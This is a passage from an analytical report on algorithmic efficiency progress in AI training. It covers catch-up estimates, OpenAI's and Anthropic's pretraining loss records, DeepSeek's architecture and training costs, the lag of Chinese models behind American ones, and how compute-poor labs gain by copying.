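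Better data is also an important source of progress. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) tested public training recipes and datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. They trained small models on combinations of the two, using up to 10¹⁹ operations, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Newer data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and newer recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent, so their combined effect was about 44-fold over six years, or a little under twofold a year.

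Patel and Han controlled the compute in their experiment, so they didn't have to guess at training budgets. But their models were tiny, and they suspect that careful data filtering matters less for large ones. The experiment also covers only published methods, which any lab could use, so it can't show which labs had better unpublished methods.

Mertens and colleagues had too few models per developer to let the developer effects change over time. If one lab's methods improved faster than the field's, their analysis counted the extra improvement in the effects of that lab's individual models, along with everything else that made those models unusual.

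### Why catch-up estimates run so high

Another measure, catch-up progress, is how quickly the compute needed to match a score falls after a model first reaches it. Estimates vary widely. The LessWrong post *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* suggests a possible sixtyfold annual improvement, while the eight-month halving time that Ho and colleagues found is equivalent to 2.8-fold a year.

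The data that Mertens and colleagues collected can produce numbers across most of this range:

| What one measures | Total fall in compute needed | Approximate annual rate |
|---|---|---|
| Shared progress, from the regression | 7.5-fold | 3.5-fold |
| Cheapest model from a major developer to score 15% | 50-fold | 14-fold |
| Cheapest model from any developer to score 15% | 8,000-fold | at least 60-fold |

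The lower rows track the model that used the least compute, so they reflect extreme cases. Models differ so much in efficiency that the lowest compute figure among several hundred will usually be lower than the lowest among twenty, even if methods have not improved. The record therefore falls partly because more developers are releasing models. A model whose recorded compute is too low is also especially likely to set the record.

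The 50-fold figure has a problem of this kind. It compares Google's Flan-UL2, at 10²³·¹ operations, with Nvidia's Minitron 4B, at 10²¹·⁴. Nvidia made Minitron 4B by cutting down a 15-billion-parameter model and retraining the smaller version on 94 billion tokens, with the larger model as its teacher. The study's compute figure for Minitron 4B matches the retraining alone. Training the larger model had taken about 7 × 10²³ operations, several times more than Flan-UL2. The saving is real for someone who already has the larger model, but it doesn't mean a lab could have reached the same score from scratch with a fiftieth of the compute.

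An inefficient starting model, as Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B are thought to have been, can also distort the estimate. Suppose a lab with good methods could have reached a score with 10 units of compute, but the first lab to reach it used 50. A year later, another lab matches the score with 5. The best methods became twice as efficient during the year, but the catch-up estimate shows a tenfold improvement.

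Training Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. Five months later, DeepSeek V3 outperformed it with less than a tenth as much training compute. At that rate, efficiency would improve more than 300-fold in a year, which is implausibly fast for algorithmic progress. Most of the gap already existed when Llama 3.1 was released, because Meta's methods were less efficient than the best available.

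Parker Whitfill criticizes the older estimates on the same grounds. If they treat all labs' software as equally good, every gap in efficiency between labs looks like progress over time. This error is especially a problem when studying how compute affects research speed. When a compute-rich lab sets a record inefficiently and a compute-poor lab matches it with less compute, the catch-up estimate makes the second lab look like a very fast innovator, even though it may have had better methods all along or copied them from a third lab.

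### The loss records of OpenAI and Anthropic

Tracking how fast a lab improves requires repeated measurements, and until recently no large American lab had published any. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released the company's record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). Pachocki wants labs to agree on common limits based on loss. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), which gives Anthropic's record and argues that loss alone is a poor basis for such limits.

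Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how to calculate a model's loss on a text. The model assigns a probability to each token that actually comes next, and the loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of those probabilities. A token given a probability of 50% has a loss of 0.69, and one given 25% has a loss of 1.39. The average is also called log-perplexity.

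OpenAI measured the log-perplexity of 13 models on a fixed set of its own code held out of training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), an analysis for the evaluation group METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines to the results for the released models. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. METR has since widened the estimate to between four and ten times, depending on how the trend is fitted, according to a Swedish news report, Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

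Anthropic's curve bends much less. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), lists values that fall from 0.313 for the first Claude in March 2023 to 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026, an average of 0.020 a year. Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best released model, scored 0.237, and its best internal model had reached 0.225 by November. From Mythos Preview to that internal model, loss fell at about 0.043 a year, roughly twice the earlier rate. (This comparison is crude, because it assigns any drop in early 2026 to the slower period and counts an unreleased model, which METR's lines for OpenAI leave out.)

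One can't rank the labs by these numbers. As Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports, each lab measured loss on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable. Percentage changes remove the difference in units, though not the difference in data:

| | Mid-2024 model | Best released model, late 2026 | Internal model, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
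| OpenAI | 0.904 (GPT-4o) | 0.761 (GPT-6.2 Astra), down 16% | 0.732, down 19% |
| Anthropic | 0.279 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 0.237 (Fable 5.2), down 15% | 0.225, down 19% |

Over roughly the same period, the two labs reduced their losses by almost the same percentage. This may be a coincidence, since some texts are more predictable than others and the same percentage reduction may be easier to achieve on one than on the other. But it is a reason not to read too much into the sevenfold figure. OpenAI's curve looks steep in 2026 largely because it was so flat before.

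### What made OpenAI's loss fall faster?

The bend in OpenAI's curve could mean that a lab with enormous research compute started finding better methods seven times as fast, which would be important evidence for this question, but there are also more ordinary explanations.

One possible explanation, from the LessWrong user gw (2026) in *gw's Shortform*, is that OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied a backlog of ordinary improvements, and then used much larger amounts of compute that it had already acquired. gw points out that Greg Brockman described a model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as the result of two years of research. OpenAI is also widely believed to have failed to scale up pretraining during those two years. gw doesn't claim to know that this explanation is correct but thinks METR should have treated it as the default.

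The numbers fit this account fairly well. OpenAI's loss fell by 0.143 in the about two and a half years from GPT-4o to GPT-6.2 Astra, or 0.057 a year. If the improvement had been steady, there would have been no noticeable break in 2026. Anthropic's loss kept falling before 2026, and its curve has no comparable break. Techkoll reports that METR also attributes part of the difference between the labs to OpenAI's flat period.

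The flat period may be partly a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that the chart may not correct for this. If the new tokens are longer on average, each one is harder to predict, so the loss per token rises even if the model is just as good. That would hide some of the progress OpenAI made before 2026. OpenAI also admits that the held-out code set is small. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the whole curve is a measurement artefact, but Mowshowitz doubts this.

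Changes in training data could also affect loss. Patel and Han did not use loss in their experiment because they were varying the training data. A model that has seen more code will predict OpenAI's code better, even if it is no better at anything else. The same problem arises when a single lab changes its data mix over several years.

### Loss misses much of the progress

Pretraining loss covers only the first stage of training. It leaves out the reinforcement learning that follows, which has produced some of the largest recent gains. According to 机器之心, GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have nearly identical losses of 0.904, 0.904 and 0.902. On Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, they score 127, 142.5 and 149. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than any of them, 0.876, but scores 137, below o1 and o3. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all have a loss of 0.279, but their scores rise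 from 130 to 140.5.

OpenAI was developing reasoning models during 2024 and 2025, though its research would appear to have stalled if judged by its loss alone. Mowshowitz interprets the loss curve to mean that almost all of the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came after pretraining.

In 2026 the two measures disagreed in the other direction. Loss fell much faster, but neither Epoch's index nor METR's own capability index shows a matching change in trend. METR researchers proposed an explanation in a note on 5 December, which Techkoll summarises. Besides differing in loss, models differ in how well they use extra output tokens, the text they produce while working on a problem. Improvements in this skill can raise benchmark scores while loss hardly changes. The researchers hypothesise that OpenAI's progress has shifted over time from one kind of improvement towards the other, and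 that its research may not have sped up overall.

### Without compute figures, loss can't isolate methods

Even a perfect record of loss would leave the main question open, because neither lab has published the compute behind each point. In a standard scaling law, loss falls with effective compute:

loss = floor + A × (efficiency × training compute)^(−α)

The floor, A and α are constants that researchers estimate from experiments. Efficiency and training compute appear in the formula only as a product. If effective compute rose twelvefold between two models, the lab may have used twelve times the compute, made its methods twelve times as efficient, or used three times the compute with methods four times as efficient. The loss would be the same in each case. Raschka says he would love to see OpenAI's plot with training compute on the horizontal axis, which is the plot one would need to separate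 efficiency from compute.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said on 4 December that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, often far less. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that Kaplan credits rapid algorithmic progress for this. An upper limit for most of one year's models isn't enough to calculate a rate of improvement. That would require Anthropic to publish the training compute for particular models, including older ones.

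The disclosure is more informative about where Anthropic's compute goes. At the chip prices and utilisation rates that Denain and Wu assume, a run of 10²⁶ operations would cost between $120 million and $560 million, or at most about 6% of the nearly $10 billion that Anthropic spent on compute in the third quarter of 2026. Serving customers accounts for much of the rest, but according to 机器之心, Kaplan also describes compute as perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning need so much of it. That fits the view that a large research budget leads to efficient methods, but the evidence comes from a company with a stake in the argument and includes no comparison with a lab that had less compute.

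### Comparing the two labs' speeds

The closest thing to a comparison of speed between labs uses capability scores. In a late-2026 note in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running LessWrong thread, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist plots each lab's best score on Epoch's index over time. OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's did not change then but roughly doubled in late 2025. nostalgebraist suspects that both labs got the same boost from large-scale reinforcement learning, but that Anthropic got it later.

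If that is right, the lab with more compute adopted an important method at least a year before the other, as one would expect if research compute speeds up discovery. But Anthropic was improving slightly faster than OpenAI before either lab accelerated, and it is again improving faster now that both have. In 2024 and 2025 it did this with considerably less compute than OpenAI.

The slopes don't isolate algorithmic progress because they also include the effect of larger training runs. Anthropic's compute spending has been growing faster than OpenAI's, so its scores could be rising faster even if both labs are improving their methods at the same rate.

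## DeepSeek and other labs with little compute

DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, is the best-known example of a lab that built strong models with few chips. It released its V3 model on 26 December 2024 and R1, a reasoning model trained from V3, on 20 January 2025 (DeepSeek, 2025). R1 briefly sent US share prices down, partly because many people concluded that AI labs would now need less compute. DeepSeek published the techniques behind both models, so others can estimate how much compute each technique saves.

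### How the techniques save compute and memory

Multi-head latent attention, which DeepSeek introduced with its V2 model in 2024, saves memory. When a language model generates a token, its attention layers use information from the earlier text. For each earlier token they store a key, used to determine whether the token is relevant, and a value, the information to pass on if it is. These keys and values make up the KV cache, which grows with the length of the text and can fill a chip's memory. Each layer of DeepSeek's later V3 model has 128 attention heads, which pick out different information. Each head would ordinarily need 128 numbers for a key and 128 for a value, so a layer would store 128 × 256 = 32,768 numbers per token. V3 instead stores 576 numbers per token in each layer and reconstructs every head's key and value from them.

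This is 57 times fewer than a separate key and value for every head would take, but few labs still use that design. In a common alternative, the heads share eight sets of keys and values, which takes 2,048 numbers per token at the same head size, or 3.6 times as many as V3 stores.

The mixture of experts saves operations. In most layers of V3, part of the network consists of 256 small networks, called experts, plus one that every token uses. A router picks eight of the 256 for each token, and the rest are not computed for that token. Google researchers had used mixtures of experts for years, and DeepSeek's contribution was to make the experts smaller and more numerous. With 16 experts, of which each token uses two, there are 120 possible combinations. Splitting each expert into four and using eight of the 64 pieces for each token takes the same compute but allows about 4.4 billion combinations,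 so the experts can specialise more narrowly.

DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token, or 5.5% of its total, so training it took 18 times fewer operations than if it had used all of them. The compute-equivalent gain is much less than 18, because a model that used every parameter would also have been better than V3.

DeepSeek's technical report on its next generation of models, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), gives the same figures for two later models. The last column is 6 × active parameters × training tokens:

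| Model | Total parameters | Active per token | Share active | Training tokens | Approximate operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3 (December 2024) | 671 billion | 37 billion | 5.5% | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| V4-Flash (April 2026) | 284 billion | 13 billion | 4.6% | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| V4-Pro (April 2026) | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 3.1% | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |

DeepSeek also trained V3 largely with 8-bit numbers, where most labs used 16-bit ones. 8-bit numbers take up less memory, and Nvidia's chips can process up to twice as many of them per second. This saves chip time and money, but it doesn't count as an efficiency gain when compute is measured in FLOP, because the number of operations stays the same. V4 stores the weights of its experts in only 4 bits. Current chips process these no faster than 8-bit weights, although DeepSeek expects that future chips could.

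GRPO, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization, reduces the compute needed for reinforcement learning. The older standard method trains a second model, often about as large as the first, to predict how well the first will do, so that the lab can tell whether an answer was better than expected. GRPO instead has the model being trained write several answers to the same problem and uses their average score as the expected score. Suppose it writes eight answers and two are right. With 1 point for a right answer, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.43 = +1.7 and each wrong one gets −0.6, and training then makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. DeepSeek still used GRPO for V4, to train separate specialist models in subjects such as mathematics and coding, which it then merged into one model.

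V4's main novelty is in how it handles long texts. In ordinary attention, each new token looks at every earlier one, so the work per token grows with the text. V4 alternates two kinds of layer that avoid most of this:

1. One kind merges the cache entries of each short run of tokens into a single entry. A small, cheap scoring network then picks the most relevant entries, and the layer reads only those.
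2. The other kind merges much longer runs of tokens and reads all the resulting entries.

Both kinds of layer also read the most recent tokens in full. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) gives the settings for V4-Flash, where 21 layers pick the top 512 entries and 20 layers read a cache with one entry for every 128 tokens. In a text of a million tokens, each of these layers therefore reads 512 or about 7,800 compressed entries rather than a million tokens.

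DeepSeek reports that at that length, V4-Pro needs 27% of the operations per token and 10% of the KV cache that its predecessor V3.2 needed. The saving is smaller for short texts, where attention is a smaller part of the computation. The saving mostly makes the model cheaper to run, but it also helps with reinforcement learning, in which the model has to write long answers.

### What V3's final run cost, and what that leaves out

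V3's final training run took 2.788 million GPU-hours on H800 chips, compared with 30.84 million on H100s for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, according to *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*. The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia made with slower connections between chips to comply with the export controls of the time. DeepSeek used 2,048 of them, so the run lasted about eight weeks.

Dividing operations by chip-hours gives about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ operations per chip-hour for both models, so the elevenfold reduction in chip time came from fewer operations rather than faster ones. The 8-bit training may only have made up for the time V3's chips spent exchanging data over slow connections.

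At $2 per GPU-hour, the run cost $5.6 million. DeepSeek stated that this figure excluded earlier research and experiments, but many reports in early 2025 treated it as the cost of developing V3. V3 combined techniques that DeepSeek had developed over the previous year in V2 and smaller research models, and the $5.6 million doesn't include that work or the ideas that failed. If final runs took the same share of R&D compute spending at DeepSeek as at Z.ai and MiniMax (12% and 23%), and V3 had been its only release that year, DeepSeek would have spent $25 million to $45 million on R&D compute. It released several other models in 2024, so it probably spent more, and salaries would add to the total.

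The comparison between R1 and o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, is less certain. Epoch AI estimates that training took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations for R1 and about 4 × 10²⁵ for o1. It calls the o1 figure a speculative guess, which assumes that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and added little compute. Epoch estimates that 3.4 × 10²⁴ of R1's operations went into V3, its base model. If the guess about o1 is right, the tenfold gap is mainly between the two base models and is hardly evidence that DeepSeek was better at reinforcement learning.

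### Did V3 beat the trend?

Soon after R1 appeared, Epoch AI argued in an article that V3 was impressive but not highly unusual, because efficiency had already been growing about threefold a year. But at that rate, V3's elevenfold saving over Llama 3.1 405B should have taken about 26 months rather than five.

The answer depends on the earlier model one compares it with:

| Earlier model | Months before V3 | V3's saving in training compute | Saving expected at 3× a year |
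|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 21 | 6× | 7× |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 8× | 1.8× |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 5 | 11× | 1.6× |

The compute figures for GPT-4 and Claude are estimates from Epoch AI, which labels the Claude figure speculative. The Llama row is the least useful because Meta's methods were already behind. V3 looks almost exactly on trend compared with GPT-4, but it also scored about 7 points higher on Epoch's index, so its compute saving at *equal* performance must have been larger than 6×. V3 was probably ahead of the trend, though by much less than the comparison with Llama suggests.

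Being ahead of the trend at one date doesn't show how fast DeepSeek was improving. Its later models are better evidence of that, because for a year DeepSeek kept building on V3 without training a much larger model. Its best score on Epoch's index rose from about 133 in December 2024 to about 145 in December 2025. Epoch estimates that R1 and its May 2025 update used only about a fifth more compute than V3, but has no compute figure for V3.2, the last of these models. The top score in the field rose by about 14 points a year with the help of larger training runs, while DeepSeek nearly kept up by improving its methods.

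That is the best evidence in this report that a lab with little compute can make fast algorithmic progress, but some of the progress came from copying. Much of the gain came from reasoning training, which OpenAI had shown to work before DeepSeek released R1.

The improvement continued with V4. In DeepSeek's own tests, V4-Flash's base model beat V3.2's on most benchmarks, even though it took about a quarter fewer operations to train than V3.

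### The lag behind American models

Every model at the top of Epoch AI's index since 2023 has been American. Epoch finds that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months.

For V4-Pro, the estimates disagree. DeepSeek put its reasoning ability about 3 to 6 months behind the best models. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that tests AI models, put the lag at about eight months. CAISI (2026) ran V4-Pro on nine benchmarks in five areas: cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It then fitted a model from educational testing, which assigns each AI model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ:

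probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI rescaled θ so that every additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. V4-Pro scored 800, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The lag is the time since American models were at V4-Pro's level. CAISI found that the closest match was GPT-5, from August 2025.

V4-Pro did much worse on some of these tests than on others. On a set of graduate-level science questions it scored 90%, against 96% for GPT-5.5, and on three mathematics competitions it was within 3 points. The large gaps were on three other tests:

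| Test | V4-Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set (abstract puzzles) | 46% | 63% | 79% |

A commenter in the forum thread *Chinese AI models are ~8 months behind and falling further behind* objects that CAISI built the first two tests itself. The commenter thinks DeepSeek tuned V4 for public benchmarks, but a less charitable interpretation is that a US agency found US models ahead on tests that only it can run. CAISI did commit to its list of benchmarks before seeing the results. V4-Pro also did badly on ARC-AGI-2, which comes from an independent foundation, so a biased choice of tests is a less likely explanation.

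The weighting is a more serious problem. CAISI weights the five areas equally, but cybersecurity and abstract reasoning have only one test each. If the same weights apply to the nine tests that V4-Pro took, the three tests in the table make up half of the result. CAISI also estimated the cybersecurity score from a subset of the tasks. Other equally reasonable weights could shorten the lag by months. A single ability score also hides that V4-Pro was nearly level in mathematics and far behind in hacking.

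DeepSeek's estimate has the opposite weakness, since DeepSeek chose the benchmarks. Neither estimate looks badly wrong. In the comments on *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post that matches models by their scores, V4-Pro is estimated to be either five months or eight to nine months behind, depending on which American models it is compared with.

Estimates varied more widely later in 2026. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute compared models on hacking skills alone. On short tasks, V4-Pro matched a model released five months earlier, and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched models from four months earlier. On a simulated multi-step attack on a company network, GLM-5.2 was nearly seven months behind and V4-Pro more than seven. The institute had measured gaps of six to ten months through most of 2025, so the lag in hacking may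 have shrunk.

Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July, divided opinion even more. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it beat the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI at front-end coding (building the visible parts of websites). According to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that K3 had overturned the usual view that Chinese models lag American ones by six to eight months. A week after the release, the British and American institutes tested K3's hacking ability. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 gained full control of the target program in none of 41 tasks, while the best American models did so in 20 on average. In *On Kimi K3*, Zvi Mowshowitz guessed that the model was six months behind overall, and at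 least four.

K3 scored 157 on Epoch's index in August, 5 or 6 points below the leader. That gap is about five months at the usual pace, and DeepSeek was a little over six months behind. Alibaba had been close a year earlier. Its Qwen3 scored 145 in July 2025, three months after OpenAI's o3 scored 147. China Economic Review's *DeepSeek launches smaller but faster AI model* (2026) reports DeepSeek's claim that V4.1-Flash, released in September 2026, beat K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 on several benchmarks and some American models on a few. In a November interview summarised in 鉅亨網's *#DeepSeek 新聞*, Kai-Fu Lee, who runs the Chinese lab 01.AI, put Anthropic's lead over Chinese open models at six months.

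A lag that stays near seven months means that the Chinese labs' models are improving about as fast as the American ones. If labs with a tenth of the compute improved their methods much more slowly, and could not copy, the lag should have grown, but it hasn't clearly grown in three years. Epoch AI guesses, with little confidence, that the gap in total compute hasn't changed much either. So the methods of the labs with less compute, including those they copied, have probably improved about as fast as everyone else's. This is little evidence of how fast they would have improved without copying.

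### How short of chips is DeepSeek?

How impressive DeepSeek's results are depends on how little compute it had, which outsiders don't know. It disclosed the chips it used for V3's final training run but not how many chips it had in total, and the V4 report doesn't name the training chips. US officials say DeepSeek trained V4 on smuggled Nvidia Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100 and H800 (Chris McGuire, *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, CFR, 2026). Nvidia needs a US licence to sell these chips in China. US officials have made a similar accusation against Moonshot, saying that it bought Blackwell systems and also rented time on foreign clouds (Ferreira, *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*, 2026).

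Technical evidence followed in November 2026 in Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, by the former OpenAI researcher Will DePue. Before training starts, a lab fills a model with random numbers, and the order in which a chip generates them depends on how many processor cores it has. Training changes the numbers but leaves traces of the originals. DePue searched for the settings that would reproduce those traces. V3 matched the older Hopper generation, which includes the H800. V4-Flash, V4-Pro and Kimi K3 matched Blackwell. The method gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had named their hardware.

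The method identifies the kind of chip that created the starting numbers, which is strong evidence but not proof that the same kind of chip was used for training. It can't show where the chips were or whether anyone broke the law to use them. The newest Alibaba and Z.ai models that DePue could read still matched Hopper, so some competitive labs seem to have trained their models without Blackwell chips.

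Even with Blackwell chips, the runs were small. DePue estimates that V4-Pro needed 2,000 to 2,500 Blackwells for two to three months, with a plausible range of 750 to 6,000. The central estimate equals about 5,000 or 6,000 H100s, or 0.3% of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025. If the two V4 runs took the same share of DeepSeek's R&D compute as final runs did at Z.ai and MiniMax, the research behind V4 needed the equivalent of about 3,000 to 5,000 Blackwells working for a year. This is a rough guess, because nobody outside DeepSeek knows the share. DeepSeek could have had several times more compute, but that would still be far less than OpenAI had.

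When DeepSeek released V4, it admitted that it lacked the chips to serve V4-Pro to most customers, which McGuire takes as a sign that export controls are working. But its research may not be equally short of chips, because a lab decides how to divide them between customers and research. DeepSeek has also been moving its customers' work to Huawei chips, which lets it use the freed Nvidia chips for experiments. On 1 December it published the software it uses to serve V4.1 on Huawei chips.

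Money is becoming less of a constraint for DeepSeek. TMTPost's *梁文锋下山，DeepSeek在找什么？* reports that the company has raised 105.5 billion yuan (roughly $15 billion) from investors led by Tencent and the battery maker CATL. That is less than a third of OpenAI's compute budget for 2026, but it would pay for far more chips than DeepSeek seems to have used for V4.

### Does scarcity make labs more efficient?

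Some people see DeepSeek as proof that a shortage of chips makes researchers inventive. Much of its work addresses specific shortages. The H800's slow connections made it inefficient to spread a mixture-of-experts model over many chips, so DeepSeek wrote software that exchanges data while the chips are calculating. For V4, it refined this software until each gigabyte per second of connection speed could support 6.1 trillion operations per second without the chips waiting for data. DeepSeek also lacked chips to serve customers, and V4's largest reported efficiency gains are in serving long texts.

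These examples are equally consistent with the weaker claim that scarcity changes which problems a lab works on without making it solve more of them. Engineers who spend months working around slow connections can't spend that time on other problems, and some of their work wouldn't improve the methods of a lab with fast connections.

Other DeepSeek techniques would help any lab. According to the Epoch AI article, latent attention and V3's changes to the mixture of experts should improve performance even at the largest scales. Rich labs therefore have good reason to look for such techniques too. A technique that cuts compute costs by 10% would save OpenAI about $5 billion on its 2026 budget, and it would have saved DeepSeek about half a million dollars on V3's final run. Saving compute is perhaps less urgent for a rich lab, though, because it may prefer to buy more chips if that is quicker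 than rewriting its software. It may also avoid a radical design because a failed run would cost so much.

It is hard to tell who has found more of these savings because the rich labs keep theirs secret. DeepSeek publishes its designs, so it gets credit for ideas that OpenAI or Google may have found earlier. Judging from V4, McGuire thinks Chinese labs are "largely keeping pace" with efficiency gains that closed American labs are also making.

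OpenAI released one open model with known training compute, which allows a rough comparison. In August 2025 its gpt-oss-120b scored 139.6 on Epoch's index after 4.9 × 10²⁴ training operations. R1 had scored 139.3 seven months earlier with slightly less compute, and Alibaba's Qwen3 had just scored 145 with about the same amount. On these numbers, the labs with less compute got better results from a training run of this size. However, OpenAI had little reason to put its best methods into a model that its rivals could examine, and it had designed this one to be cheap to run. Benchmark tuning and alleged training on American models' outputs may also have raised the Chinese scores. The factor of 2.3 that Mertens and colleagues found for DeepSeek doesn't resolve the question, because their compute figures contain errors.

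However, Epoch AI points out that OpenAI and Google developed modern transformer-based language models, scaling laws and reasoning models, all of which changed the field more than anything from DeepSeek. Those labs had plenty of compute, though they may not have needed it for these discoveries.

If scarce compute were the main cause of DeepSeek's efficiency, DeepSeek should innovate less as it gets more and better chips. V4 is an early test of this. DeepSeek appears to have trained it on much better hardware than V3, yet V4 changed the architecture at least as much as any earlier DeepSeek model did. This is only weak evidence against scarcity as the main cause, because DeepSeek was still short of chips to serve its customers, and the biggest changes made serving cheaper.

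## How much compute-poor labs gain by copying

The Chinese labs have stayed roughly seven months behind the American leaders despite having far less compute. Copying could explain this even if discovery depends heavily on compute. Suppose Big Lab finds nine improvements a year and Small Lab finds three, with no overlap, and each improvement makes training 1.2 times as efficient. Without copying, Big Lab becomes 5.2 times as efficient in a year and Small Lab 1.7 times. If each copies everything the other finds, both become 8.9 times as efficient, although Big Lab made three-quarters of the discoveries.

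In practice, copying takes time, but the delay affects how efficient a lab's methods are more than how fast they improve. If the best methods become three times as efficient every year, the leader's methods are 1.4 times as efficient as those of a lab that copies everything four months late, and 1.9 times as efficient if the delay is seven months. As long as the delay stays the same, the follower improves as fast as the leader without discovering anything itself.

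### Papers, staff and knowing that something works

Labs can copy the most detail from papers and open weights. In *DeepSeek-R1*, a paper first posted in January 2025, DeepSeek gave the reward rules for its reasoning model, the learning rate, the number of answers it sampled per question (16) and two ideas that had failed. It also released the model's weights. Compute-poor labs could start using all of this the same day, but so could compute-rich labs such as OpenAI and Google.

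Staff who change jobs can pass on unpublished knowledge, such as which experiments a lab abandoned. How quickly this happens is mostly guesswork. In an Epoch AI essay on compute-poor labs, Anson Ho mentions researchers who left OpenAI for Mistral, a smaller French lab, but also the many who leave universities for compute-rich companies. DeepSeek lists nearly 200 contributors to R1 and marks five of them as having left. One well-placed researcher who leaves may be enough to spread a method. But richer labs can pay more, so they probably gain more from staff moves than they lose.

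A lab can also learn from a rival's success alone that a problem is solvable and worth a lot of effort. Ho's example is AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small academic team built a rival, RoseTTAFold, within seven months, knowing the general design but not the specific architecture or training methods. RoseTTAFold scored 80% on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2, and Ho estimates that it used about half the training compute. The 10-point gap may have been due to the details the team didn't have.

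### How reasoning models spread after o1

OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, describing the training only in outline and hiding the model's full reasoning from users. Alibaba released a preview of its reasoning model, QwQ-32B, that November, and DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. R1 scored 79.8% on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest, and the December version of o1 scored 79.2%. DeepSeek thus matched o1 on this test about four months after OpenAI announced it. The lag behind OpenAI's discovery was longer, since OpenAI had presumably finished the first version of o1 some time before announcing it.

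Ho has heard a rumour that Anthropic reproduced the method within about two weeks. However, Anthropic didn't release a reasoning model until Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, and nostalgebraist estimates that its capability scores didn't start rising faster until late that year. If the rumour is true, Anthropic worked out the basic idea quickly, and most of the delay came from scaling it up and turning it into a product.

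DeepSeek could learn from o1 that long reasoning worked, but it still had to do a good deal of research to find an approach that produced it. It first tried reinforcement learning on two small models, with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters. Their answers got longer and more repetitive, but neither model improved much on AIME. The method started to work only when DeepSeek moved to models with 32 billion parameters or more. DeepSeek also tried scoring each reasoning step separately and using a tree search like AlphaGo's, but gave up on both.

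It is less clear whether R1 also learned from OpenAI's outputs. DeepSeek says it did not intentionally include synthetic data from OpenAI in V3's pretraining, but admits that some of the web pages it collected contained a significant number of answers from OpenAI's models. To check whether its method needed such material, DeepSeek ran reinforcement learning on Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba had released a month before o1. The resulting model scored 22.3% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version. So the method works on a model that can't have been trained on o1's reasoning, although DeepSeek may still have got the idea from o1.

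After R1's release, other groups could start from DeepSeek's weights. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to replicate the model, describes one by the Skywork team. The team took a 32-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs and used more reinforcement learning to raise its AIME score from 72.6% to 79.7%. Within a few months, outsiders had matched R1 on this test with a smaller model, without needing their own base model or the experiments that led to R1.

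### What distillation passes on

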